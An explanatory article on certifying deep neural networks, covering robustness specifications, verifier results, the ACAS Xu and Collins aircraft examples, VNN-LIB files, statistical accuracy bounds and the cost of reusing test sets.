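# Certifying deep neural networks during training, tuning and deployment

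## What a certificate states and when it is issued

A deep neural network is a function whose parameters an optimisation procedure has fitted to example data. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes them through a series of simple operations called layers, and returns another list of numbers. A classifier returns one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test inputs kept out of training.

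That figure does not measure how the network behaves on inputs close to the tested ones. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino et al., 2023) reproduces the best-known case, in which faint noise changes a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The paper also lists physical versions, such as patches that make a vehicle's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

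Certifying a network means producing evidence that it behaves as specified on a stated set of inputs, including untested ones. Regulatory approval, by contrast, is described in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) as a trusted authority's assertion, based on evidence, that a whole application has some property. A technical certificate covers one network and one specification. It can at most be part of the evidence for approval, because local robustness results do not by themselves justify a claim that a system is safe, as *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) argues.

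### Specifications and local robustness

A specification pairs a precondition φ, the set of inputs it covers, with a postcondition ψ, the set of outputs it allows. A network f meets the specification when every output it gives on an input from φ lies in ψ, which *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) writes as f(φ) ⊆ ψ.

Some specifications are global: they make no reference to any particular test input. An example is a rule that a network estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part must answer within a certain range whenever its sensor readings lie within certain ranges. Global specifications give stronger guarantees, but Singh and colleagues point out that they are hard to write for images and text, where a single pixel or token carries no clear meaning of its own. Most work on classifiers therefore uses local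 specifications, which cover a neighbourhood of one given input. The commonest is local robustness. Writing F(x) for the class that the network predicts on x, the network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the size of the change. The usual choice for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 2/255 lets every pixel value change simultaneously by up to two brightness steps. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, each with up to five permitted settings, so there are up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ possible images, too many to test individually.

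A classifier can be locally robust even where its prediction is wrong. Singh and colleagues note that a classifier that always predicts the same class is robust everywhere but useless. Developers therefore normally require both robustness and a correct prediction.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. For local robustness, it usually works with a margin, the score of the true class minus the score of a rival class. *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), defines the task as finding the smallest margin within the radius. If that minimum is above zero for every rival, the network is robust at the input. Suppose the margin at the original image is 0.7. If the minimum within the radius is −0.1, the altered image with that margin is a counterexample. In many cases, though, the verifier can compute only a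 lower bound on the minimum. A lower bound of 0.05 proves robustness, but a lower bound of −0.3 is inconclusive because the true minimum might still be positive.

A verifier can return three results: proved, refuted (with a counterexample) or undecided. It is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and a certificate can be relied on only if the verifier is sound. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every specification. Completeness can require a lot of computation, because deciding local robustness is NP-complete even for plain networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero), and the running time of the known complete methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Every practical run has a time limit, so even complete verifiers can return "undecided". Some papers and tools report both refuted and undecided cases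 as "not verified". A team that gets this answer should check whether it comes with a counterexample, since only a counterexample shows that the network violates the specification.

In the 2026 round of the yearly competition for these tools, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94 and an early prototype gave 955. Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it can contain mistakes. A refutation is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample. Proofs are harder to check, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

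Rounding causes a subtler problem, because specifications and most proofs concern exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes with limited precision and its output can depend on the order of the additions. The competition's organisers reran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample violated the specification only when they allowed an error of 10⁻⁴, they gave the tool its points but did not treat the result as refuting another tool's proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks built to detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. An ordinary network contains no such trap, but a cautious team will still record the hardware and software along with the certificate, and will distrust proofs with a margin close to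 zero.

### Three kinds of evidence

A proof covers every input in the specified set and can be wrong only because of bugs or rounding. A statistical bound comes from random sampling and can be wrong with a small probability that the team sets beforehand. On the public leaderboard that Mangal and colleagues cite, the confidence must be at least 99.9 per cent in most cases. The main statistical method is randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the underlying network.

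An attack searches for a counterexample to the specification. Projected gradient descent, the standard baseline, repeatedly shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the network's error and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted radius. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, combines four attacks. An attack that succeeds proves the specification false, but attacks can never certify a specification, because a stronger one might find a counterexample that the others missed.

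### Three accuracies and their order

Each kind of evidence leads to its own summary figure over a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and on which a given set of attacks finds no counterexample. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness at the stated radius. Take ten made-up test inputs:

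| Inputs | Prediction | Attack | Verifier | Robust in truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | correct | finds nothing | proved | yes |
| 6–7 | correct | finds nothing | undecided | unknown |
| 8–9 | correct | finds a counterexample | refuted | no |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | not needed | counts as a failure |

Clean accuracy is 90 per cent, empirical robust accuracy 70 per cent and certified accuracy 50 per cent. The team wants to know the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust. It is at least 50 per cent, because inputs 1 to 5 have proofs, and at most 70 per cent, because inputs 8 and 9 have counterexamples and input 10 is misclassified. Only inputs 6 and 7 are undecided. If a longer run proves one of them and refutes the other, certified and empirical robust accuracy will both be 60 per cent.

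The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy depends largely on how the network was trained. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both, along with clean accuracy, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 2/255. A network they trained with certification in mind reached 79.21 per cent clean, 68.38 per cent under AutoAttack and 65.20 per cent certified, so its true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, which are about three points apart. A second network, which they trained only to withstand attacks, scored higher on the first two measures, at 88.67 and 72.41 per cent, but its certified accuracy was about zero.

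That zero is a rough estimate, because it rests on the verifier failing to prove any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Even if it could prove robustness on a quarter of the network's images, it would fail on ten in a row about one time in eighteen. But *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods, shows the same pattern on handwritten digits (the MNIST set) at a radius of 0.1. A network trained against attacks had 98.95 per cent accuracy under attack and almost no certified accuracy, while one from certified training had 98.58 per cent under attack and 98.52 per cent certified. So a network with certified accuracy near zero may still be robust in a way that present verifiers cannot prove. The team using it knows only that its true robust accuracy lies between zero and its accuracy under attack.

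### What certified accuracy guarantees

A proof of local robustness concerns one test input, and users will send others. Mangal and colleagues supplied the missing link with a theorem. Let inputs come from a distribution D, and let an adversary change each of them in any way it likes by at most ε. Call the resulting distribution D′. Then, for every such D′,

certified accuracy on D ≤ accuracy on D′.

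The published theorem has a strict inequality, but its proof gives "at most". The theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within ε of every input that D can produce.

To prove the inequality, suppose an adversary adds a permitted change δ to a randomly drawn input x. By the second assumption, x + δ has the same correct label as x. The network's success on x + δ is at least its success under the worst permitted change. If the network is correct on x and a sound verifier has proved it robust there, its prediction stays correct even under the worst change. Averaging over all x gives the inequality. The proof directly uses only the constant labels, but these require the separation, because two differently labelled inputs less than 2ε apart would have a midpoint within ε of both, and that midpoint would need two labels.

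The theorem uses certified accuracy over the whole distribution, while a team measures it on a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the accuracy measured on n independent test inputs exceeds the true accuracy by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). A measured accuracy of 65.20 per cent on 10,000 images therefore supports a claim of at least 63.68 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, the 50 per cent measured on the ten inputs above supports a claim of at least 2 per cent.

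The assumption that differently labelled images lie more than 2ε apart appears to hold in standard datasets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, confirmed it for four of them at the usual radii, after setting aside a handful of duplicates and noisy images. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair of training images is 0.212 apart, while 2ε is about 0.06. The assumption that the correct label stays constant within the radius is less realistic. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at radius 0.4 on changes within that radius that alter what people see, such as turning a 3 into a 5. On digits they had altered by hand, the classifier agreed with human labellers in only 12 per cent of cases.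 The proofs were valid, but the specification required the classifier to keep the same label even when the correct label had changed.

The separation assumption fails at a radius of 0.4, because the closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, which is less than 2ε = 0.8. The assumption holds at 0.3, but an automatic version of the same procedure still changed the label that humans gave to 21 per cent of the digits. Distances between the images in a dataset therefore cannot show that labels stay constant in the space around them. The problem also occurs beyond digits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small human study on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and estimated that about 10 per cent of attacked images no longer fit their original label.

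If the true label changes somewhere within the radius for a share q of inputs, the same argument still guarantees an accuracy of at least the certified accuracy minus q. Melis and colleagues' best certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 was 35.84 per cent, so if q is 10 per cent, the guaranteed accuracy is about 26 per cent.

### Three points of use and the development cycle

Certification can be applied during training, to the finished model, or to each prediction in operation. During training, the verifier's bounds are part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the parameters move towards a network that is easier to prove robust. The bounds must be differentiable and fast enough to compute for thousands of batches. Understanding certified training therefore requires knowing how a verifier computes its bounds.

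Certifying a finished model measures its certified accuracy on held-out data, and the verifier may take minutes per input. In operation, certification applies to a single prediction. The verifier checks local robustness around the incoming input, which an adversary may already have altered. If the check succeeds and the unaltered original lies within the radius, the original gets the same class, so the alteration has not changed the prediction. The prediction can still be wrong, because the network may misclassify the original as well. A failed check gives no guarantee, and the system can abstain or call in a person.

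Mangal and colleagues hold that certification is mainly useful when it starts in training, and the near-zero figures above support this for image classifiers. But a team that receives a finished network from elsewhere can only measure that network.

Singh and colleagues place these steps in a development cycle. The team collects representative data and trains a network for accuracy. A domain expert then writes specifications, by hand or with an algorithm, and the team verifies the network against them. The standard for deployment can be that a significant fraction of the specifications hold, rather than all of them. If the network falls short, the team repairs it, for example by fine-tuning (further training from its current parameters), and verifies it again, repeating until accuracy, safety and running cost are in acceptable balance. A refuted specification comes with a counterexample that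 the team can use in the repair, whereas an undecided one may need only more time or a tighter verifier.

After deployment, the team monitors incoming data for drift, meaning inputs unlike those in the training distribution. When drift appears, samples of the new inputs go to the domain experts, who write new specifications for them. The network is then repaired again or fully retrained.

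## Writing the specification

A verifier checks only the specification it receives, so any mistake in the specification carries over into the certificate. The team has to choose a property and the set of inputs on which it must hold. It also has to decide whether it can state the property globally or only around test points, in which case it has to choose a radius and the number of test points. This section first illustrates these choices with two aircraft systems whose inputs are all physical quantities, then turns to images and text, which are harder.

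### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict". It originally looked up its advice in a 2-gigabyte table, which engineers replaced with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a wrong answer between the simulated cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore wrote ten properties the networks should satisfy and tried to prove them.

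Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The right advice also depends on the previous advisory and on the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, so there is a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of that time. Each network returns one score per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

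Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. The network must not report clear of conflict:

| Part | Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| | angle to intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| | relative heading | 3.10 to 3.1416 radians (almost head-on) |
| | own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
| | intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |
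| Postcondition | scores | at least one advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict" |

Katz and colleagues give only lower limits for the speeds, so the upper limits here come from property 7, their widest property. They applied property 3 to 42 of the networks. The other three are for cases where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for about a minute or more. Katz and colleagues presumably left these out because "clear of conflict" is a sensible answer in such cases.

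Property 3 is global because it refers to no test input, but it covers only a small region of the input space. It does not apply when the intruder is 1,801 feet away, for example. Property 7 covers distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles and nearly all speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, a volume about forty million times as large.

When a property is refuted, either the network or the property may be wrong. Property 2 required that the "clear of conflict" advisory never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks it applied to, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Property 8 failed on the one network it applied to. The counterexample showed that the network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to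 correct this by retraining.

A set of properties can also be too easy to pass. Singh and colleagues' example of the constant classifier showed that a robust network can still be useless, and the ten ACAS Xu properties have a similar gap. For 43 of the 45 networks, a replacement that always returned the same five scores could pass every property assigned to that network. The other two networks have properties that require "clear of conflict" in one region and forbid it in another. A team can close this gap by writing properties that require different answers in different regions and by also testing accuracy.

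Even a full set of these proofs would guarantee only what a controller does at single moments, whereas a collision results from a sequence of advisories and manoeuvres (*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, 2021). In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined bounds on the networks' outputs with a model of how the aircraft can move, and proved whole encounters safe for systems inspired by the ACAS X family. The result depends on the assumed limits on aircraft motion. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

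### The Collins remaining-useful-life network

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied a second example. Its networks take a window of recent sensor readings, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and estimate how much longer a component will last, so that airlines can service each part when it needs it. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) used data on the wear of mechanical bearings. The same application was the industrial case in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, in which Collins Aerospace and the European aviation regulator, EASA, studied how formal proofs could support the approval of machine learning.

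The output f(x) is a length of time, so "the prediction stays the same" is not a usable requirement. Mangal and colleagues note that the definition of robustness for such networks depends on what the output is for. Ladner and colleagues list three types of property for the Collins networks, which one can write as follows:

- Robustness: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ t, where x′ differs from a test input x by 5 to 40 per cent in between 2 and 16 of the readings.
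- Monotonicity: f(x′) ≤ f(x), where x′ shifts readings by 5 to 20 per cent in the direction that indicates more wear.
- If-then: a ≤ f(x) ≤ b whenever the readings lie in given ranges.

Robustness and monotonicity are local properties here, because a script picks the points x at random from a test set, while the if-then properties are global. The team must choose the tolerance t based on how the estimate will be used, because an error of ten hours may be harmless when planning a yearly overhaul but serious in flight. A network that always output "100 hours" would pass every robustness and monotonicity property in this form, but it would fail at least one of any two if-then properties whose output ranges do not overlap.

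### ONNX and VNN-LIB

A verifier needs the network and the specification as files. ONNX is the usual exchange format for trained networks and stores their layers and parameters. VNN-LIB is the matching format for specifications, and Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call it the de facto standard. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the verifier searches for an input that fits the description. In version 2.0, after a line with the version number, property 3 looks roughly like this:

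```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 1500.0) (<= X[0] 1800.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.06) (<= X[1] 0.06)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 3.10) (<= X[2] 3.1416)))
(assert (and (>= X[3] 980.0) (<= X[3] 1200.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[4] 960.0) (<= X[4] 1200.0)))
(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
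```

X holds the inputs in the order of the table, and Y[0] is the score for clear of conflict. The last assertion is the negated postcondition, that no other advisory scores lower than clear of conflict. A result of "unsatisfiable" means no input satisfies all the assertions, so the property is proved. "Satisfiable" means the verifier has found a counterexample.

This reversal makes mistakes easy. If the last line states the required output instead of its opposite, the verifier will return "satisfiable" for a good network. If two limits are swapped, so that the distance must be above 1,800 and below 1,500 feet, no input meets the precondition and the proof is worthless. Finding one input that meets the precondition guards against this second mistake. Many networks take rescaled inputs, so the limits must also be in the units the network uses.

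Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on 14 December 2025 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It also had no formal meaning and no way to state which kind of numbers an author meant. In version 2.0, "real" allows the verifier to treat the network as exact arithmetic, even though the deployed program makes rounding errors, while "float32" refers to 32-bit computation.

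Version 1.0 also allowed only one network with one input and one output. Authors worked around this by changing the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark whose proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, because the property compared the two. Roy and colleagues object that merging networks in this way means verifying a different file from the one in use. Version 2.0 lets an author declare the same network twice and compare the two outputs, which a global monotonicity property requires. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu, available only in the new version. ONNX still lacks a formal definition of what its operations compute, so a team should record the versions of both formats with each certificate.

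### Radius and number of test points

For a local property, the radius should come from the disturbance the system has to withstand, such as sensor error. A single radius suits pixels, which share a scale, but makes no sense in the raw units of ACAS Xu, where 0.06 is about three and a half degrees of angle but less than an inch of distance.

The distance between classes limits how large the radius can be. The two closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so their neighbourhoods meet at a radius of 0.106 (27/255), and no classifier can satisfy both specifications. Benchmarks use much smaller radii, typically 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255, although a human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some labels change even at 8/255.

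ACAS Xu has no such gap between classes, because its inputs vary continuously and the correct advisory may change very close to a test point. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness at five arbitrary points with radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Three points passed at every radius, while two failed at 0.05. Those failures may be faults, or the correct advisory may change within that distance. The researchers conclude that each point needs its own threshold. They also suggest searching for the largest radius at which the verifier can prove robustness. This is a useful measurement but a poor way to set the requirement, since the network would pass automatically.

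The number of test inputs determines how precisely the team can estimate certified accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin at 99 per cent confidence is 15 percentage points for 100 inputs, 5 points for 1,000 and 1.5 points for 10,000. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per input, 10,000 inputs could occupy one machine for 116 days.

The team should draw the sample at random and not filter it. Competition benchmarks often use 100 or 200 images, and their proposers remove those that a simple method can already prove. Removing the easy images makes the benchmark better for comparing verifiers, but the share proved is then not an estimate of certified accuracy.

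### Images, text and the limits of global properties

Global robustness needs a different definition from local robustness. If a classifier had to keep the same prediction within a fixed distance of every point in a continuous range of inputs, its prediction could never change, so only a constant classifier would pass. Katz and colleagues therefore require each score to differ by at most ε between any two inputs at most δ apart. To check this, the verifier has to handle two copies of the network over the whole input space, and they could prove the property only for small networks.

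No set of pixel ranges describes "a street with a stop sign in it", so image specifications are usually local, covering only images within a small pixel distance of a given image. This distance is a poor measure of everyday changes. If a camera moves slightly and shifts a black digit on a white background by one pixel, some pixels at the digit's edge go from 0 to 1. This is a distance of 1, more than 100 times a radius of 2/255. A radius large enough to include the shifted digit would include every possible image.

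The alternative is to describe the change itself. Singh and colleagues give the example of requiring the same class for every rotation of an image within ±d degrees. Ladner and colleagues describe several such benchmarks. One computes the lowest and highest value of each pixel as a camera moves. A proof over those ranges covers the movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. The movements are also tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark puts a second network in front of a digit classifier to generate sheared (slanted) digits. If the generated digits differ from real sheared digits, the proof is still valid but covers the wrong images.

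Text has no natural notion of a small change, so the safeNLP benchmark converts each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. It also converts generated rewordings that keep the sentence's meaning, then requires the network to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all these points. The box can also contain points that match no sentence, and it may leave out rewordings that were not generated.

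### The dispute over distance-based specifications

Mangal and colleagues report two objections to specifying robustness by distance, citing Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Hendrycks and colleagues (2021). The first is that such specifications are too weak, because real attackers need not limit themselves to small changes. The second is that they are too strong, because they assume an attacker who can set every pixel at will. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign fits neither assumption, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

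In reply, Mangal and colleagues call robustness to small changes a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They add that nobody can formally define, in general, when two images are similar in meaning. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

A proof at 2/255 gives no protection against the sticker, so the objection about weakness is correct that a pass guarantees little. But that is not a reason to drop the requirement, because an attacker who can alter an image file freely can also alter it slightly. The argument for treating the proof as a minimum requirement seems sound for a filter that checks photographs uploaded by strangers.

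The case for requiring robustness to an attacker who controls every pixel is weaker where outsiders cannot alter the data between the camera and the network. A proof of such robustness still covers weaker attackers. But a counterexample that needs coordinated changes to 3,072 values may never occur in such a system, which could be safe without this kind of robustness. Requiring it also reduced clean accuracy by over nine points in Melis and colleagues' experiment. The Collins properties avoid much of this difficulty by allowing at most 16 readings to change at a time.

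Mangal and colleagues are probably right that no general definition of similarity of meaning is available, but a development team only needs a list of the changes its system will meet. Many of these changes have a formula, as Mangal and colleagues accept for rotation. They also cite findings that robustness to small pixel changes can improve robustness to other changes, but such an improvement does not prove that the system is robust to those other changes. A team that expects its camera to tilt should therefore write a separate property for tilting, whatever pixel radius it has already certified.

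## Testing accuracy and robustness on data

After writing a specification, a team usually tests the network before trying to prove anything about it. The team measures accuracy on labelled test inputs and attacks the same inputs to search for counterexamples to local robustness. Test accuracy can support a guarantee about unseen inputs from the same distribution. Accuracy under attack is weaker evidence because it gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

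### From a test score to a guarantee

Suppose a network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test inputs correctly. Its true accuracy, the probability that it is right on a fresh input from the same distribution, may be lower than 95 per cent, because the sample may have been a lucky one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much luck is plausible. Setting its bound on the probability of an overestimate by t, exp(−2nt²), equal to the error δ that the team will accept, and solving for t, gives the margin

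t = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.22 percentage points, so the team can claim an accuracy of at least 93.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, and this generality makes it loose for a network that is nearly always right. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact distribution of right-or-wrong results instead. If the network fails on k of n inputs, the upper bound on its failure rate is the p that solves

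Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. At this failure rate, a result as good as the observed one would occur with probability δ, and at any higher rate it would be rarer still. For 500 failures in 10,000 the solution is 5.37 per cent, so the accuracy is at least 94.6 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality would need more than 100,000 inputs to give so small a margin. The same bound returns in randomised smoothing, where it applies to the votes.

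Both bounds assume that the team drew the test inputs independently from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use, and that the team stopped changing the network before testing it on them.

### Very small failure rates

If the network makes no mistakes, the sum has only one term and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, n is 2,995. As a rule of thumb, a team needs 3/p inputs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below p. A single failure raises the requirement for 0.1 per cent to about 4,740 inputs.

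The number of test inputs needed is inversely proportional to the target error rate. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million correctly labelled inputs on which the network makes no mistakes, and a rate below one in a billion takes three billion. Even with no failures, the 1.5 million simulated encounters in the early tests of ACAS Xu could only have supported a rate below two in a million, and only for encounters like those the simulator generates. If the team then changes the network, it has to start the count again.

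A zero-failure test also rejects many networks that are good enough. A network with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. A team that wants to pass reliably must build a network with a failure rate well below the target or plan a larger test that allows some failures. Either way, it should fix the sample size and the permitted number of failures in advance, as part of its release gate, because testing until the score looks good enough would invalidate the bound.

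### What it costs to reuse a test set

Labels are expensive, so teams test one model after another on the same data. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains why this undermines the calculation. Once the choice of model depends on earlier test results, the model is no longer independent of the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly. A developer builds on the changes that passed, and if one passed through luck on these particular inputs, the next model may benefit from the same luck.

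In 2019 Renggli and colleagues presented ease.ml/ci, which adapts continuous integration to machine learning. Continuous integration is the software practice of testing every change automatically before accepting it. In ease.ml/ci the team writes a condition that each new model must meet, together with a margin and an error probability, and the system works out how many labels the test needs. Take a margin of one percentage point and an error probability of 0.001. For one model, Hoeffding's inequality gives

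n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 labels.

Suppose the team instead tests 32 models that it fixed in advance. The chance that at least one score is misleading is at most the sum of the chances for the 32 scores, so each score may have only a 0.001/32 chance of being misleading. This raises n to about 51,900.

Now let the team choose each model after seeing whether the earlier ones passed or failed. There is one possible first model. There are two possible second models, one that the team would build after a pass and one that it would build after a failure, then four possible third models, and so on. Over 32 rounds this makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2³¹ = 2³² − 1 possible models. The test set plays no part in what each of them looks like. It only determines which of them the team actually builds. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to every one, with the error probability divided by about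 4.3 billion:

n = ln(2³²/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 145,400 labels.

Billions of possibilities raise the required number of labels, n, only about fourfold because n depends on the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Each further model adds about 3,500 labels. Giving each of the 32 models its own fresh test set, at the same overall error probability, would take about 1.66 million labels in total.

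The same formula shows what other policies would cost:

| Feedback to the developers over 32 rounds | Possible models | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail; retire the test set at the first pass | 32 | 51,900 |
| Pass or fail; retire it at the third pass | 5,488 | 77,600 |
| Pass or fail; never retire it | about 4.3 × 10⁹ | 145,400 |
| Accuracy rounded to a whole percentage point | about 10⁶² | 750,000 |

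Showing developers a model's score requires far more test data than showing them only whether the model passed. If developers retire the test set after the first pass, testing up to 32 models requires no more data than testing 32 models fixed in advance, because the only sequence of results that leads to another test is one in which every model has failed.

Most teams cannot afford even 145,400 labels, and Renggli and colleagues were aiming for about 2,000 per test. One way to need fewer labels is to compare the new model with the old one instead of measuring each separately. When both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the team needs labels only for inputs on which the models disagree.

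### Later work on reuse

In *Building Continuous Integration Services for Machine Learning*, Karlas, Interlandi and colleagues (2020) turned the theory into a service that works with existing development tools. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) presents a companion system that manages overfitting during development.

Other researchers have made repeated testing on the same data less conservative. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a group that includes staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, start from the same tree of 2ᵀ − 1 possible models for T rounds. They address medical software, where large test sets are hard to collect and most updates are minor. They argue that dividing the error probability equally wastes most of it on histories that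 will never happen. In their procedures, an approved update passes its share of the error probability on to later tests. The procedures also take into account that successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In experiments, they controlled the error rate and approved substantially more of the beneficial updates.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and keep whatever scores better. Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which candidate, if any, it has accepted. It counts the new system's wins and losses on the test inputs where the old and new systems differ, then calculates how likely so many wins would be if each disagreement were decided by a coin toss. The threshold becomes stricter as the number of possible histories grows. With one candidate per round, an overall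 error probability of 0.05 and half of each round's allowance assigned to this test, a candidate needs 63 wins out of 100 disagreements in the first round and 75 in the tenth round after two acceptances.

Sun and colleagues then tested the method on forest-cover prediction in runs of 200 rounds, with a language model proposing up to eight changes per round. Under other evaluation schemes, up to 20.7 per cent of the accepted changes were false improvements, as measured on separate data. Under REUSE, no accepted changes were false improvements, and the final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar count of possible acceptance histories to set the size of its test sets.

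### Does reuse do harm in practice?

The sample sizes above protect against any developer, even one trying to cheat. Ordinary developers seem to overfit the test set much less. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred public machine-learning competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. Researchers have also collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to small differences in the data rather than to reuse of the test set.

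That result is reassuring about reusing test data, but it raises doubts about the guarantee itself. A fall of 3 per cent is larger than the 1.22-point margin for 10,000 inputs, even though the new data were meant to follow the same distribution. For many teams, a mismatch between test data and operational data is probably a bigger danger than repeated testing.

Test-set reuse is still a concern for two reasons. First, an automated agent that proposes eight changes a round for 200 rounds uses a test set much more heavily than a person does, and Sun and colleagues' false acceptances came from such agents. Second, teams now compare models on several measures at once. Allouah and Duchi prove that the test-set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of measures, up to a limit. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. They submitted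 thousands of random combinations of two models, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine these by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the resulting model came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 48.5 per cent of trials on average. When it showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, this happened in 95.2 per cent.

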